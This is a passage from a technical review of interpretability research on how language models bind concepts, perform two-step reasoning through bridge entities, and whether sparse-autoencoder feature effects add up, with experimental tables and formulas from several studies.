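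In their most informative test, they fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. If the model used an unrelated direction for every pair of word and role, the formula could not have predicted the direction for a pair that was missing from the fit.

Other successes of the formula are less decisive. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* uses it to calculate what patching would insert when the subject changes from "actor" to "linguist", and inserting the calculated change has almost exactly the same effects as ordinary patching. But a scheme with a separate direction for each pair would predict the same change. The formula also fits language models less closely, in some cases explaining a little over 60% of the variance, compared with over 90% for models designed to summarise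 sentences.

A network could build such vectors without multiplying two activations. For any fixed role, the formula just applies a fixed matrix to the filler:

h ≈ A·cats + B·dogs + C·chase + b

Here A is the matrix for subjects, B for objects and C for verbs. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) point out that attention layers do something similar. One head could find the subject, apply A to it and copy the result, while another does the same for the object with B.

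*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) looks for the same structure in a small transformer trained on Othello moves. Ordinary probes read the model's board with 192 directions, one for each of three states (own piece, opponent's piece or empty) on each of 64 squares. A tensor-product probe with 52 dimensions for squares and two for states also reached 99% accuracy, and edits based on it changed the model's moves as expected. However, with 64 dimensions for squares, the probe could reproduce any set of ordinary probes, so a reduction to 52 is only modest evidence that the directions share a structure.

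### How feature dictionaries misread bindings

Each scheme can mislead someone who studies a model with a sparse autoencoder. If the network encodes subjects and objects with different matrices, Wattenberg and Viégas expect the autoencoder's dictionary to list every concept twice, once for each role. They call these duplicates echo features. With a tensor product of two sets of m concepts, the dictionary could need m² entries. It would list "red square" and "red triangle" as unrelated features and omit combinations that are too rare in the data.

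*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* calculates such a dictionary directly from the tensor-product formula, with one entry per word and role. This dictionary reconstructs the activation vectors nearly as well as a trained one.

Tags are harder still to interpret. An entry for the second tag would respond to Bob, Thailand and a blue triangle, which share only their place in a list. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that tags might even be effectively random from one text to the next, in which case there would be no pattern for a dictionary to capture. The later work on order makes this less likely, at least for short lists, because it produced working tags by averaging over many prompts, which would fail if the tags were random.

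Lists of active words also lose the pairing. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) gave each word in the vocabulary the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word. They tested whether the part of the activation vector made up of the 16 most active word directions shows who did what to whom. At the end of a sentence, probes on the full vector identified the roles with about 98% accuracy in three models, but probes on the 16-direction part reached only 57 to 59%, no better than probes on random directions.

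The full-vector probes failed on new pairs of nouns, however. This is what a tensor product would predict, because the difference between "the doctor treated the nurse" and the reverse is a product that includes the two nouns:

(doctor − nurse) × (agent − patient)

We would then have no reason to expect a probe trained on doctors and nurses to work for drivers and passengers. Its accuracy on them was about 28%, well below chance. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the setup of the test, so the result is weak support for this explanation.

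### Coloured shapes in vision language models

Vision language models turn an image into a sequence of vectors, one for each small patch, and process them together with the text. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied how three such models represent 36 objects, covering every combination of six colours and six shapes. For each object, they averaged the vectors from images that showed it alone in 81 positions, subtracted the overall average and scaled the result to length one. As an alternative to this vector, they also trained a probe for each object and used the probe's direction.

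To turn object A into object B, they changed every patch vector:

h′ = h − (h·v_A)·v_A + (h·v_A)·v_B

This replaces the component along A's direction with an equal component along B's, so patches that show A should change most. An attempt succeeded only if the model reported B, stopped reporting A and still reported a third object, C. Another method limited the probe directions to the ten dimensions in which they varied most.

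| | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's accuracy at detecting objects | 99.9% | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Steering with probe directions | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Steering with limited probe directions | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| Steering with averages | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |

A nearly perfect detector can thus be useless for intervention. Suppose, for example, that "red square" has the direction (1, 0) and "red triangle" has (0.8, 0.6). A probe along (0.6, −0.8) gives 0.6 for the first and exactly 0 for the second, so it separates them perfectly. But adding the probe's direction to an activation vector is quite different from adding the direction for "red square". When a probe has to rule out many similar objects, its direction can end up nearly at right angles to the one the model uses. Another type of probe that Savietto and colleagues trained on Qwen was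 worse at detecting objects (88.3%) but far better for steering (53.5%).

Savietto and colleagues take the success of averages in Qwen and Gemma as a sign that binding is additive, with each object's vector being the sum of a colour and a shape. The steering result alone doesn't establish this, because they computed each average from images of the whole object and didn't build it from a colour vector and a shape vector. The limited probes are better evidence. Six colours and six shapes that simply add up vary in only 5 + 5 = 10 dimensions, and limiting the probes to ten made them much more effective. The vectors were also more similar for objects that shared a colour or shape, whichever one it was, but tensor products can produce that pattern too. A direct test would be the two-by-two comparison applied to the vectors themselves:

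red square − blue square − red triangle + blue triangle

The result is zero if colour and shape only add up. But then the sum for a red square and a blue triangle is the same as for a blue square and a red triangle, so addition in one vector can describe a single object but can't distinguish these two pairs. These models have 256 patch vectors per image, so "red" and "square" can share some patches while "blue" and "triangle" share others. Location would then indicate which colour belongs to which shape.

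### Errors when objects' vectors overlap

Savietto and colleagues also asked the models whether a particular object, such as a purple heart, was present among up to 40 others. For each image, they measured the overlap between that object's vector and the vector for the most similar other object. Accuracy fell as the overlap rose, with correlations between −0.90 and −0.97 when the object was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. The models missed objects that were present and reported objects that weren't, such as a purple heart in a picture of purple stars and blue hearts. Psychologists call this second error an illusory conjunction, and people make it too when they see a scene only briefly.

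These correlations come from averages over groups of images, which hide variation between individual images. Overlap in this task also depends mostly on whether two objects share a colour or shape, so the vectors may predict little more than a count of shared properties would. In a second task, which avoids this problem, the models picked the colour most similar to a target. Overlap between colour vectors predicted the models' confidence better (correlations of 0.78 to 0.84) than distance on the colour wheel did (0.60 to 0.66). Neither experiment changed the overlap to see whether errors followed, so overlap may not cause the errors.

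### Which scheme models use for which task

The evidence for tags is strongest for short lists in a text, such as names paired with countries. Swapping the tags of only the names or only the countries changes the model's answer, while swapping both at once leaves it correct. Under this scheme, the model needs no joint feature for "Alice" and "France", and brings them together only when a question makes it compare tags. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) similarly reports that when objects move between boxes, models tend to work out a box's contents when asked, without keeping a running record.

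Tensor products are the best-supported account of how one vector records the pairings in a whole sentence, mainly because the fitted formula extends to new pairs. On this account, the vector already contains the pairings before any question is asked. For coloured shapes in images, the results fit a model that adds colour and shape features within each patch and separates objects by location, but they don't rule out a tensor product. There is little evidence that models generally use an unrelated feature for each pair. Such features make more sense when a small set of pairs recurs constantly, as with the final digits in Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition, which have only 100 combinations.

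## Does a model form an intermediate concept before it answers?

In two-step questions such as the one about Dallas, the second step starts from the result of the first. Researchers call each step a hop and the item that links two hops, here Texas, the bridge entity. Bridge entities make good test cases because they appear in neither the question nor the answer. If "Texas" becomes active while a model processes the sentence about Dallas, the model has derived it.

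### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues ran the Dallas sentence through a simplified copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. They drew a graph showing which active features strengthened or weakened which others, and grouped features with related meanings. One path leads from "Dallas" to "Texas", and another from "capital" to "say a capital". The paths meet at "say Austin", which raises the score for "Austin".

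Because the graph describes only the copy, the researchers tested it against the model. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal strength. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" almost unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with words that were not capitals.

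They also swapped the intermediate concept. They ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. Then, in the original sentence, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is stronger evidence than the suppression tests because it inserts a concept. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, but some required stronger activation.

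The swap shows that the model uses "Texas" to reach "Austin", but it is weaker evidence that "Texas" and "capital" combine in the second step. If "Texas" only added to the scores of Texan cities and "capital" only added to the scores of capitals, replacing "Texas" with "California" would still give "Sacramento". Both groups also connect directly to the output "Austin", as well as through "say Austin". The two-by-two test would need to be run on "say Austin" to find out whether it responds to more than the sum of its inputs.

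Some "Dallas" features also raise the score for "Austin" without going through "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied. When the model names Michael Jordan's sport, for example, one route leads from features for Jordan to "basketball", while another leads from the word "sport" to sports in general. An answer can therefore depend partly on an intermediate concept and partly on direct associations.

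It is hard to judge from these cases how common such intermediate steps are, because they come from the roughly one quarter of prompts that the method could explain. Even for those prompts, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model computes.

Intermediate concepts can also form long before the model uses them. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Suppressing both features at the line break and activating one for "green" changed which word the model was likely to end the line with. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

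### Tasks with and without a readable intermediate

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for intermediate concepts in 18 kinds of two-step task. Each prompt gave ten example inputs with their answers, then a new input, without naming the steps. One task was to find the opposite of an English word and translate it into Spanish, as in "bogus", "authentic", "auténtico". Another was to give the birth year of a film's director, as in *Cape Fear*, Martin Scorsese, 1942.

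To read the intermediate layers, they used a method called the logit lens. It scores tokens at earlier layers in the same way as the model does after the last one, by comparing the activation vector with an output direction for each token:

score of a token at layer k = activation vector at layer k · output direction of that token

If "authentic" gets one of the highest scores in a middle layer, the model has probably computed the opposite of "bogus" by then. Khandelwal and Pavlick scored each intermediate answer as 1 divided by its token's rank, which gives 1 for the top token and 0.1 for the tenth. For each example, they took the highest value across all layers and relevant token positions. They mainly studied Llama 3 3B, a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters, and used only examples in which it answered each step and the whole question correctly. Twelve tasks had enough such examples.

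In the Spanish task, the opposite of the word was clearly readable before its translation was. In the film task, the director was not readable at any layer, although the model gave the right year. Similar tasks could also differ. When the model added a number and doubled the result, whether an intermediate was readable depended on whether the number was 10 or 100.

For 82% of individual examples, the measure was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. The figure was 77 to 85% in four other models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that models use both two-step processing and direct mapping. However, the measure exaggerates the split between low and high values, because a value of at least 0.5 means that the token ranked first or second, and a value below 0.1 means that it ranked eleventh or lower. Only ranks three to ten lie in between, out of a vocabulary of many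 thousands of tokens.

They tested whether the model uses the readable intermediates by patching activations between tasks with the same first step. For example, they could take the vector in which "practical" was most readable from a run that translates the opposite of "philosophical" into German, and insert it into a run that translates the opposite of "bogus" into Spanish. If the vector carries the concept "practical", the Spanish run should move towards "práctico", which neither run would have produced alone. On average, the score for the original answer fell sharply, and the score for the new word in Spanish rose. The score for the new word in German rose by a similar amount, so the patched vectors also carried something about the output language or the finished translation. The effects were generally larger when the intermediate was readable.

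### When models skip the intermediate

The use of direct mapping depended on how the model's word vectors were arranged. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for one fixed vector t that leads from the input to the answer:

output direction of the answer ≈ input embedding + t

If the answers in a task differ from the inputs by a roughly constant vector t, the same kind of relation as the one between "king" and "queen", the model could in principle get close to the answer by adding t to the input, without computing the intermediate concept. For each task, t was fitted on 100 examples and tested on the rest. The better adding t worked for a task, the less readable the intermediate concept was (r² = 0.65). This relationship accounts for 65% of the variation between tasks, and the average over all five models was 66%.

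This correlation is based on about a dozen tasks, three of which differ only in the language of the translation. It also fell to 0.30 with a different method of reading the intermediates. The measurements used only the first token of each answer, which complicates the film task. Llama 3 splits a birth year such as 1942 into "194" and "2", so the task mostly tests whether the model gets the decade right. A model might guess the decade of the director's birth from the period of the film, without identifying the director.

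Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, show that a network can even answer new two-step questions by adding up separate effects. They trained small networks from scratch on synthetic facts. The training data contained each single step but no two-step questions. The simplest network had one layer, in which every input token adds a fixed number of points to every possible output. An invented example with Dallas shows how such a network can work:

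| Input | Texas | Austin | California | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "state of" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| "capital of" | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **"Dallas" + "state of"** | **5** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **All three** | 5 | **6** | 2 | 4 |

The network answers "Texas" when asked which state Dallas is in and "Austin" when asked for that state's capital. It gets the second answer right because "Dallas" already makes "Austin" slightly more likely, not because it uses "Texas" to find "Austin".

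The network learned such associations only if the training data also contained examples that repeat the bridge entity, such as "Texas" followed by "Texas", which Lin and colleagues call the identity bridge. With these examples, the network learns to give points to both "Texas" and "Austin" when the input is "Texas". The input "Dallas" also needs to give points to "Texas". Because training tends to find weights with few independent patterns, "Dallas" acquires the whole pattern, including the points for "Austin". Lin and colleagues prove that, in the simplest version of the task, the one-layer network answers the two-step questions correctly with the identity bridge and fails without it.

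Adding points works less well when each subject has several relations. A relation adds the same points to an answer whatever the subject, so the sums often cannot identify the right answer for every pairing. Accuracy fell as Lin and colleagues increased the number of relations from one to nine, both in the one-layer network and in standard GPT-2-style transformers. They take this as a sign that the transformers use a similar shortcut. Accuracy recovered when they trained the transformers with smaller starting weights or a stronger penalty on large weights. The activation vectors for a subject and relation also moved closer to those for the bridge entity, as expected if the network had begun to compute that entity.

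Pretrained language models showed signs of the same direct association. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned them on single facts, then tested them with prompts that skipped the intermediate step, such as asking in which city a novel "was born". When fine-tuning enabled a model to answer the full question about the author's birthplace, it also raised the probability of the right city on the shortened prompt. This correlation does not show that one change caused the other.

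### Why an unreadable concept may still be present

The logit lens finds a concept only if the model stores it along the output direction of the corresponding word. Suppose the output direction for "Scorsese" is (1, 0), but in a middle layer the model stores the film's director along (0, 1). The activation vector is then h = (0, 1), and the two readings are:

logit lens: (0, 1) · (1, 0) = 0

probe trained on directors: (0, 1) · (0, 1) = 1

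The director is fully present, and a later layer could use it, but the logit lens gives zero.

*When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this difference can be. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times, starting each pass from the result of the previous one. The researchers trained looped transformers on synthetic biographies and tried to read facts, such as a person's birth city, after each pass. After the first pass, the models' own output layer predicted the facts worse than uniform guessing in all eight configurations tested, by 1.2 to 94 bits. When the researchers trained a linear adjustment to apply to the same activation vectors before the output layer, the results ranged from 0.6 bits worse than guessing to 5.3 bits better.

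Even a trained readout can miss a concept that the model encodes nonlinearly, stores at another token position or spreads over several positions. Khandelwal and Pavlick's patching experiment doesn't rule this out for the film task. They patched every example at one layer and a typical token position, chosen because readable intermediates tended to peak there, so they would also have missed an unreadable intermediate stored elsewhere.

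Newer methods for reading a model's internal states may find more intermediate concepts. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which identifies the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that these concepts also represent intermediate reasoning steps that the model does not write out.

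### Answers that appear before their intermediates

If a model works through a chain of facts step by step, each bridge entity should become readable in an earlier layer than the next. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* on two pretrained models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion), using ordinary questions with two to four hops. They inserted an activation vector into a separate prompt that makes the model describe the vector, and checked whether the description named an entity in the chain.

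The table shows the earliest layer at which the researchers could read each entity from Llama 3, averaged over questions the model answered correctly. They read the bridge entity, which is the answer to the first hop, at the last token of the question's subject, and the final answer at the last token of the whole question.

| Hops | First bridge entity | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
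| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

With two hops, the order is as expected. With four, the answer is readable before the entity the model would have to derive it from. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion and found it more often as the number of hops increased. The same averages for GPT-J show no reversal (5.4 and 9.5 with four hops), but GPT-J answered only 42 of the four-hop questions correctly, while Llama 3 answered 275.

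Liu and colleagues suggest that models do not strictly follow the chain. The wording of a long question may indicate likely answers, which the early layers retrieve at the last token while other layers are still resolving the bridge entities. For example, a question that ends by asking for the capital of a country makes some capitals more likely before the model has identified the country. Later attention layers then select among the candidates.

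A concept can become readable early without influencing the answer. Liu and colleagues disturbed individual activations and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. Disturbing the early layers of GPT-J had a larger effect at the last tokens than at the subject, especially for questions with more hops. In Llama 3, the effect was much smaller at the last tokens than at the subject. Llama 3, whose averages show the reversal, therefore seems to depend less on the early signal. Descriptions from early layers are also noisy and can include an entity's name by chance, so the researchers repeated the analysis with two filters. The answer still came before the first bridge entity for four-hop questions in Llama 3.

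### When both steps work but the whole question fails

Models sometimes answer each step correctly on its own but fail when they have to combine them. Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap in 2022. Khandelwal and Pavlick define it as the share of examples that a model gets wrong as a whole, out of those for which it gets every separate step right. They measured it on four tasks with 100 examples each, using models released in 2024 and 2025:

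| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B and 405B | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1B and 32B | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but the improvement slowed with size, and Llama 3 did no better with 405 billion parameters than with 70 billion. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini can write out the bridge entity before they answer, so they don't have to complete both steps internally. Some of the gap may also come from the prompts, which left the models to infer the task from examples. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added instructions such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it.

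Khandelwal and Pavlick could often read the intermediate concept even in examples that the model got wrong, which suggests that errors do not always come from failing to form it. Across tasks, its readability was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22).

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a different cause in a small transformer. It had eight layers and a width of 768, and they trained it from scratch on synthetic facts, so they knew exactly what it had seen. Training included every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-step questions. The researchers then tested the model on new two-step questions:

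| Fact for the first step appeared in two-step training | Fact for the second step appeared in two-step training | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Succeeds |
| No | Yes | Succeeds later in training |
| Yes | No | Fails |
| No | No | Fails |

By layer 5, the model had usually formed the bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues replaced its activation vector at that layer with one for the same entity, taken from a different fact. Early in training, the replacement usually disrupted the answer, so the model represented the same entity differently depending on which fact had led to it. As training went on, the replacement increasingly left the answer unchanged, and accuracy on new questions rose. This happened first for facts that had appeared in two-step questions and later for the others, which matches the order of the two successes in the table. Replacing the vector with random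 noise did disrupt the answers, so later layers were using the vector.

The failures came from the second step. When the model processes a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only convert it into an output. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that, for single facts, a simple linear function predicts the last layer's vector almost perfectly from the vector at layer 5. In a two-step question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, and the upper layers have to look up the second fact. If that fact never appeared as a second step in training, the upper layers have not learned to look it up, even though the lower layers can.

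If this explanation is right, letting the model use its lower layers twice should help. When Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, the model succeeded on all four kinds of question. Training only the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as activation vectors instead of words, also helped.

Other failures may occur because the model passes the bridge entity on too weakly. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) examines two-step questions in several languages and identifies attention heads that contribute to the answer. Disabling these heads made correct answers much less likely. Amplifying them corrected some wrong answers without changing the model's weights, so the necessary facts must already have been available.

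### Replacing an intermediate in a chain of ten steps

The looped models in Massoli and colleagues' experiments also allow a more precise test of whether later steps use a bridge entity. The main model runs a block of four layers, each with a width of 768, six times. Another group had trained it from scratch on about 2,000 synthetic facts that link 200 entities through 10 relations. Each question gives a starting entity and a list of relations, and training rewarded only the final answer. Probes could still read the bridge entities, which appeared in the order of the chain over successive passes.

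In questions with ten steps, Massoli and colleagues identified the last bridge entity that the model had reliably computed by the start of each pass. They replaced it with the entity from another question that had a different start but the same remaining relations. They changed only the part of the activation vector that lies along the directions the probe uses to distinguish entities:

h′ = h + P(h_other − h)

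Here h is the original vector, h_other is the vector from the other question, and P keeps only the part of their difference that lies along those directions, which span 199 of the 768 dimensions. The table shows how often the model then gave the answer that follows from the inserted entity. For comparison, the researchers also replaced the whole vector, and made changes of the same size within 199 random dimensions.

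| Replacement before pass | Entity directions | Whole vector | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.2% | 98.4% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 94.3% | 96.2% | 18.8% |
| 4 | 79.1% | 84.3% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 88.4% | 92.4% | 20.8% |

The entity directions account for nearly all of the whole vector's effect. The random directions have some effect, which is unsurprising because a random quarter of the dimensions captures part of the difference between the entities.

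The model then worked through the remaining steps from the inserted entity. After a replacement before pass 2, 3 or 4, one more pass usually produced the next two entities in the new chain, and sometimes a third, but the fourth was almost unaffected. The new final answer hardly ever appeared before the fifth pass. If the inserted vector had already contained the final answer, that answer should have appeared sooner.

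Massoli and colleagues also took the same entity from a question that had reached it through different relations and inserted it. The model kept its original answer in more than 99.5% of cases, whereas inserting a different entity had usually changed the answer. The two results meet the substitution test, the strictest grade of evidence for a combined feature. Each step combines the current entity with a relation to produce a new entity, and the next step uses that entity regardless of how the model arrived at it.

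The evidence comes from one small model trained on synthetic data that required it to link long chains of facts. The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 used models trained on ordinary text, which offers many more shortcuts.

### Word meaning and output language

In translation, a model can keep two concepts separate until its final layers. To translate "lemon" into Italian, it needs the word's meaning and the target language. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 2 7B, a pretrained model with 32 layers, handles these two concepts.

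They ran one prompt that translates the German word for "book" into Italian and another that translates the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They then copied the activation vector at the last token from the "book" prompt into the "lemon" prompt, one layer at a time:

| Patched layer | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

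In the middle layers, the patch changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. At that stage, the last token already contains the output language but has not yet received the word's meaning from the earlier token. To change only the meaning, Dumas and colleagues patched the token of the word being translated, from a given layer onwards. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model usually answered with "book" in Chinese.

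These results leave open whether the meaning itself is tied to the language of the input. The model could have one representation for the German word for "book" and an unrelated one for the Spanish word. Dumas and colleagues therefore averaged the vectors for "book" from prompts in five input languages. If each vector is the sum of a shared meaning and a language, the average keeps the meaning intact:

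average = book + average of the five languages

The model translated the average of the representations better than the vector from a single language. If the representations were unrelated, their average would be a mixture that the model could not easily translate. Results were similar in six other models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. But the words were simple, and concepts specific to one language might behave differently.

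A model could translate "lemon" into Italian without a combined feature for "lemon in Italian". The meaning could raise the score of the word for "lemon" in every language, and the output language could raise the score of every Italian word. "Limone" would get both increases and have the highest score. The Dallas question is different because the model has to find a state that isn't named in the prompt.

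The order in which the two concepts appear varies by task. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order when models recalled facts in several languages instead of translating words. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has some features that work across languages and others that are specific to one. The share of cross-language features was larger than in a smaller model. They could also change the requested operation separately from the word. When they replaced "antonym" with "synonym" in a prompt that asked for the opposite of "small", the model answered "little" instead of "large".

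## Can the joint effect of several concepts be predicted from their separate effects?

If the effects of separate concepts add up, researchers can predict the effect of any combination from one measurement per concept. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) measured how well these predictions work in language models.

### Removing random sets of features

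For each prompt, Ma and colleagues took the activation vector at one layer and token position and used a sparse autoencoder to find the 16 most active features. Each feature contributes its direction multiplied by its strength. The researchers kept a random set S of the features and removed the contributions of the others:

h(S) = h − (sum of the contributions of features outside S)

The rest of the vector stayed the same, including the part that the autoencoder did not reproduce, so keeping all 16 features left the original vector unchanged. The researchers then ran the model's remaining layers and recorded one number, such as the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms.

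They did this for 384 random sets per prompt, giving each feature an even chance of staying. They used 256 of the sets to fit a formula with only single effects:

predicted output = constant + sum of the effects of the features kept

They also fitted a formula with an extra term for each of the 120 possible pairs of features. Each term applies only when both features in the pair stay. They then tested both formulas on the other 128 sets.

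### The additivity residual

The additivity residual is the share of the variation in the output that single effects miss:

residual = average squared error of the best single-effect formula / variance of the output

A residual of 0.05 means that single effects explain 95% of the variance. For two features, it follows directly from the interaction in the two-by-two test:

residual = interaction² / (16 × variance)

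| Case | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction | Variance | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Extra joint effect | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.07 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1875 | 0.33 |
| Exactly one of A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.25 | 1 |

In the second row, the two features together raise the output by 5, although their separate effects add up to only 3. The residual is still 7%, because the best formula doesn't have to use the effect each feature has alone. It gives A an effect of 3, the average of its effects without B (2) and with B (4). It gives B an effect of 2 and sets the constant to −0.5. The four predictions are −0.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 4.5, and each is wrong by 0.5. The average squared error is therefore 0.25, which is 7% of the output's variance of 3.5.

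In the third row, the output depends entirely on the combination of concepts, yet their separate effects explain two thirds of the variance. A small residual means that adding up the separate effects predicts the output well, but the network may still contain substantial interactions.

### Small residuals in most settings

Ma and colleagues tested three main models, Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, on six tasks, and four smaller models on one of them. The typical residual was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task. This is unsurprising, since the residual cannot be negative and a network with nonlinear layers is hardly ever exactly additive. Numerical error does not explain the result, because the residual was zero to twelve decimal places when the researchers measured a weighted sum of the activation vector instead of the model's output.

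The size of the residuals is more informative. At the layers Ma and colleagues mainly studied (22 in Gemma, 24 in Mistral and 21 in Llama), the median residual ranged from 0.015 for the indirect-object task in Mistral to 0.082 for choosing a pronoun in Llama. The separate effects therefore explained about 92 to 98% of the variance. In all three models, recalling facts was less additive than copying a name or making a verb agree with its subject.

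The residual also depends on how many features the researchers include. For a number-comparison task in the small model Gemma-3 1B, it rose from 0.046 with 6 features to 0.087 with 20.

To find out whether any set of directions would do as well, Ma and colleagues mixed the 16 contributions into 16 new vectors with the same sum. For three contributions c₁, c₂ and c₃, one such mixture is:

−⅓c₁ + ⅔c₂ + ⅔c₃

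⅔c₁ − ⅓c₂ + ⅔c₃

⅔c₁ + ⅔c₂ − ⅓c₃

Removing one of these rotated directions changes all three features at once. The original features had a lower residual than the rotated directions in all 18 comparisons. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, the residual was 0.0218 for the original features and 0.1196 for the rotated directions. For number comparison in the same model, the two were almost equal, at 0.0646 and 0.0656.

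These results suggest that the autoencoder's features are closer than arbitrary directions to the units that later layers use. But the rotated directions can produce strengths that a feature never normally has. In the example, keeping only the first vector leaves c₁ at minus one third of its normal strength, and strengths in a sparse autoencoder are normally never negative. Some of the difference may therefore come from unusual activations.

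### What pairs of features add

Adding terms for pairs improved the predictions in all 18 combinations of main model and task. Ma and colleagues ranked the 128 test sets by predicted output and by measured output. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.978 with single effects alone and 0.996 with pairs added. Adding 120 randomly chosen terms for groups of three features did worse than adding the 120 pair terms in every case, so the improvement didn't come merely from having more terms.

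The difference matters most when someone wants to find the best combination. On average, the set that the single-effect formula ranked highest fell short of the best set by 2.7% of the full range of outputs. When the formula included pairs, the average shortfall was 0.5%.

These pair terms describe the model's output, whereas the interaction terms that Koromilas and colleagues added to an autoencoder help reconstruct the activation vector. Ma and colleagues compared six autoencoders trained on the same layer of Gemma-3 1B and found that reconstruction error was nearly unrelated to how well single effects predicted the model's output.

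### Why effects look more additive in later layers

Effects at layer 22 can be nearly additive even if the model combined the concepts earlier, because the features at that layer may already be combinations. Suppose a and b both equal 1, layer 10 computes c = ReLU(a + b − 1), and the final output is 3c. Removing both a and b, only a, only b, or neither before layer 10 gives outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 3, and a residual of one third. At layer 22, the activation vector contains the features a, b and c, but the output depends only on c, so the residual is zero even though the network combined a and b. In the Dallas prompt, "say Austin" could likewise be one of the 16 features, and its effect might add to those of the others.

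How predictable the joint effect is also depends on how much computation the network has left. After the last layer, every logit is a weighted sum of the entries of the activation vector, apart from a rescaling step. The joint effect of almost any directions at that point is therefore close to the sum of their separate effects, whatever the directions represent.

Ma and colleagues measured residuals at several layers for three of the tasks. The table shows the median residual at the earliest and latest layers they tested.

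| Model (layers) | Copying a name | Recalling facts | Indirect-object task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B (9 and 29) | 0.112 → 0.012 | 0.172 → 0.076 | 0.226 → 0.073 |
| Mistral-7B (8 and 24) | 0.177 → 0.020 | 0.266 → 0.055 | 0.127 → 0.015 |
| Llama-3.1 8B (8 and 27) | 0.200 → 0.256 | 0.282 → 0.092 | 0.215 → 0.177 |

The residual fell in eight of the nine cases, and it also fell in eight of nine for the rotated directions. Those directions are arbitrary mixtures, so part of the trend comes from having less computation left. The experiment doesn't show how much comes from combinations that earlier layers have already computed. Neither explanation easily accounts for Llama's residual for copying, which fell to 0.045 at layer 21 and then rose to 0.256 at layer 27, with only a few layers left.

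Interactions were also more complicated in early layers. Pairs of features explained 34 to 69% of the residual at the earliest layers and 71 to 86% at the latest ones. The rest comes from interactions among three or more features and from errors in fitting the formulas.

Smaller interventions also make effects look more additive, as does patching between similar prompts. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings. For example, if a and b are each 0.5 or 1 instead of 0 or 1, the four outputs of the unit ReLU(a + b − 1) are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. These are perfectly additive, so a mild intervention could miss a combination that the network computes.

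The experiment could also miss combinations because the researchers chose features that were highly active, whether or not they mattered for the task. And they changed the vector at only one token position, so later layers could still get the same concepts from other positions.

### Adding directions is less predictable than removing them

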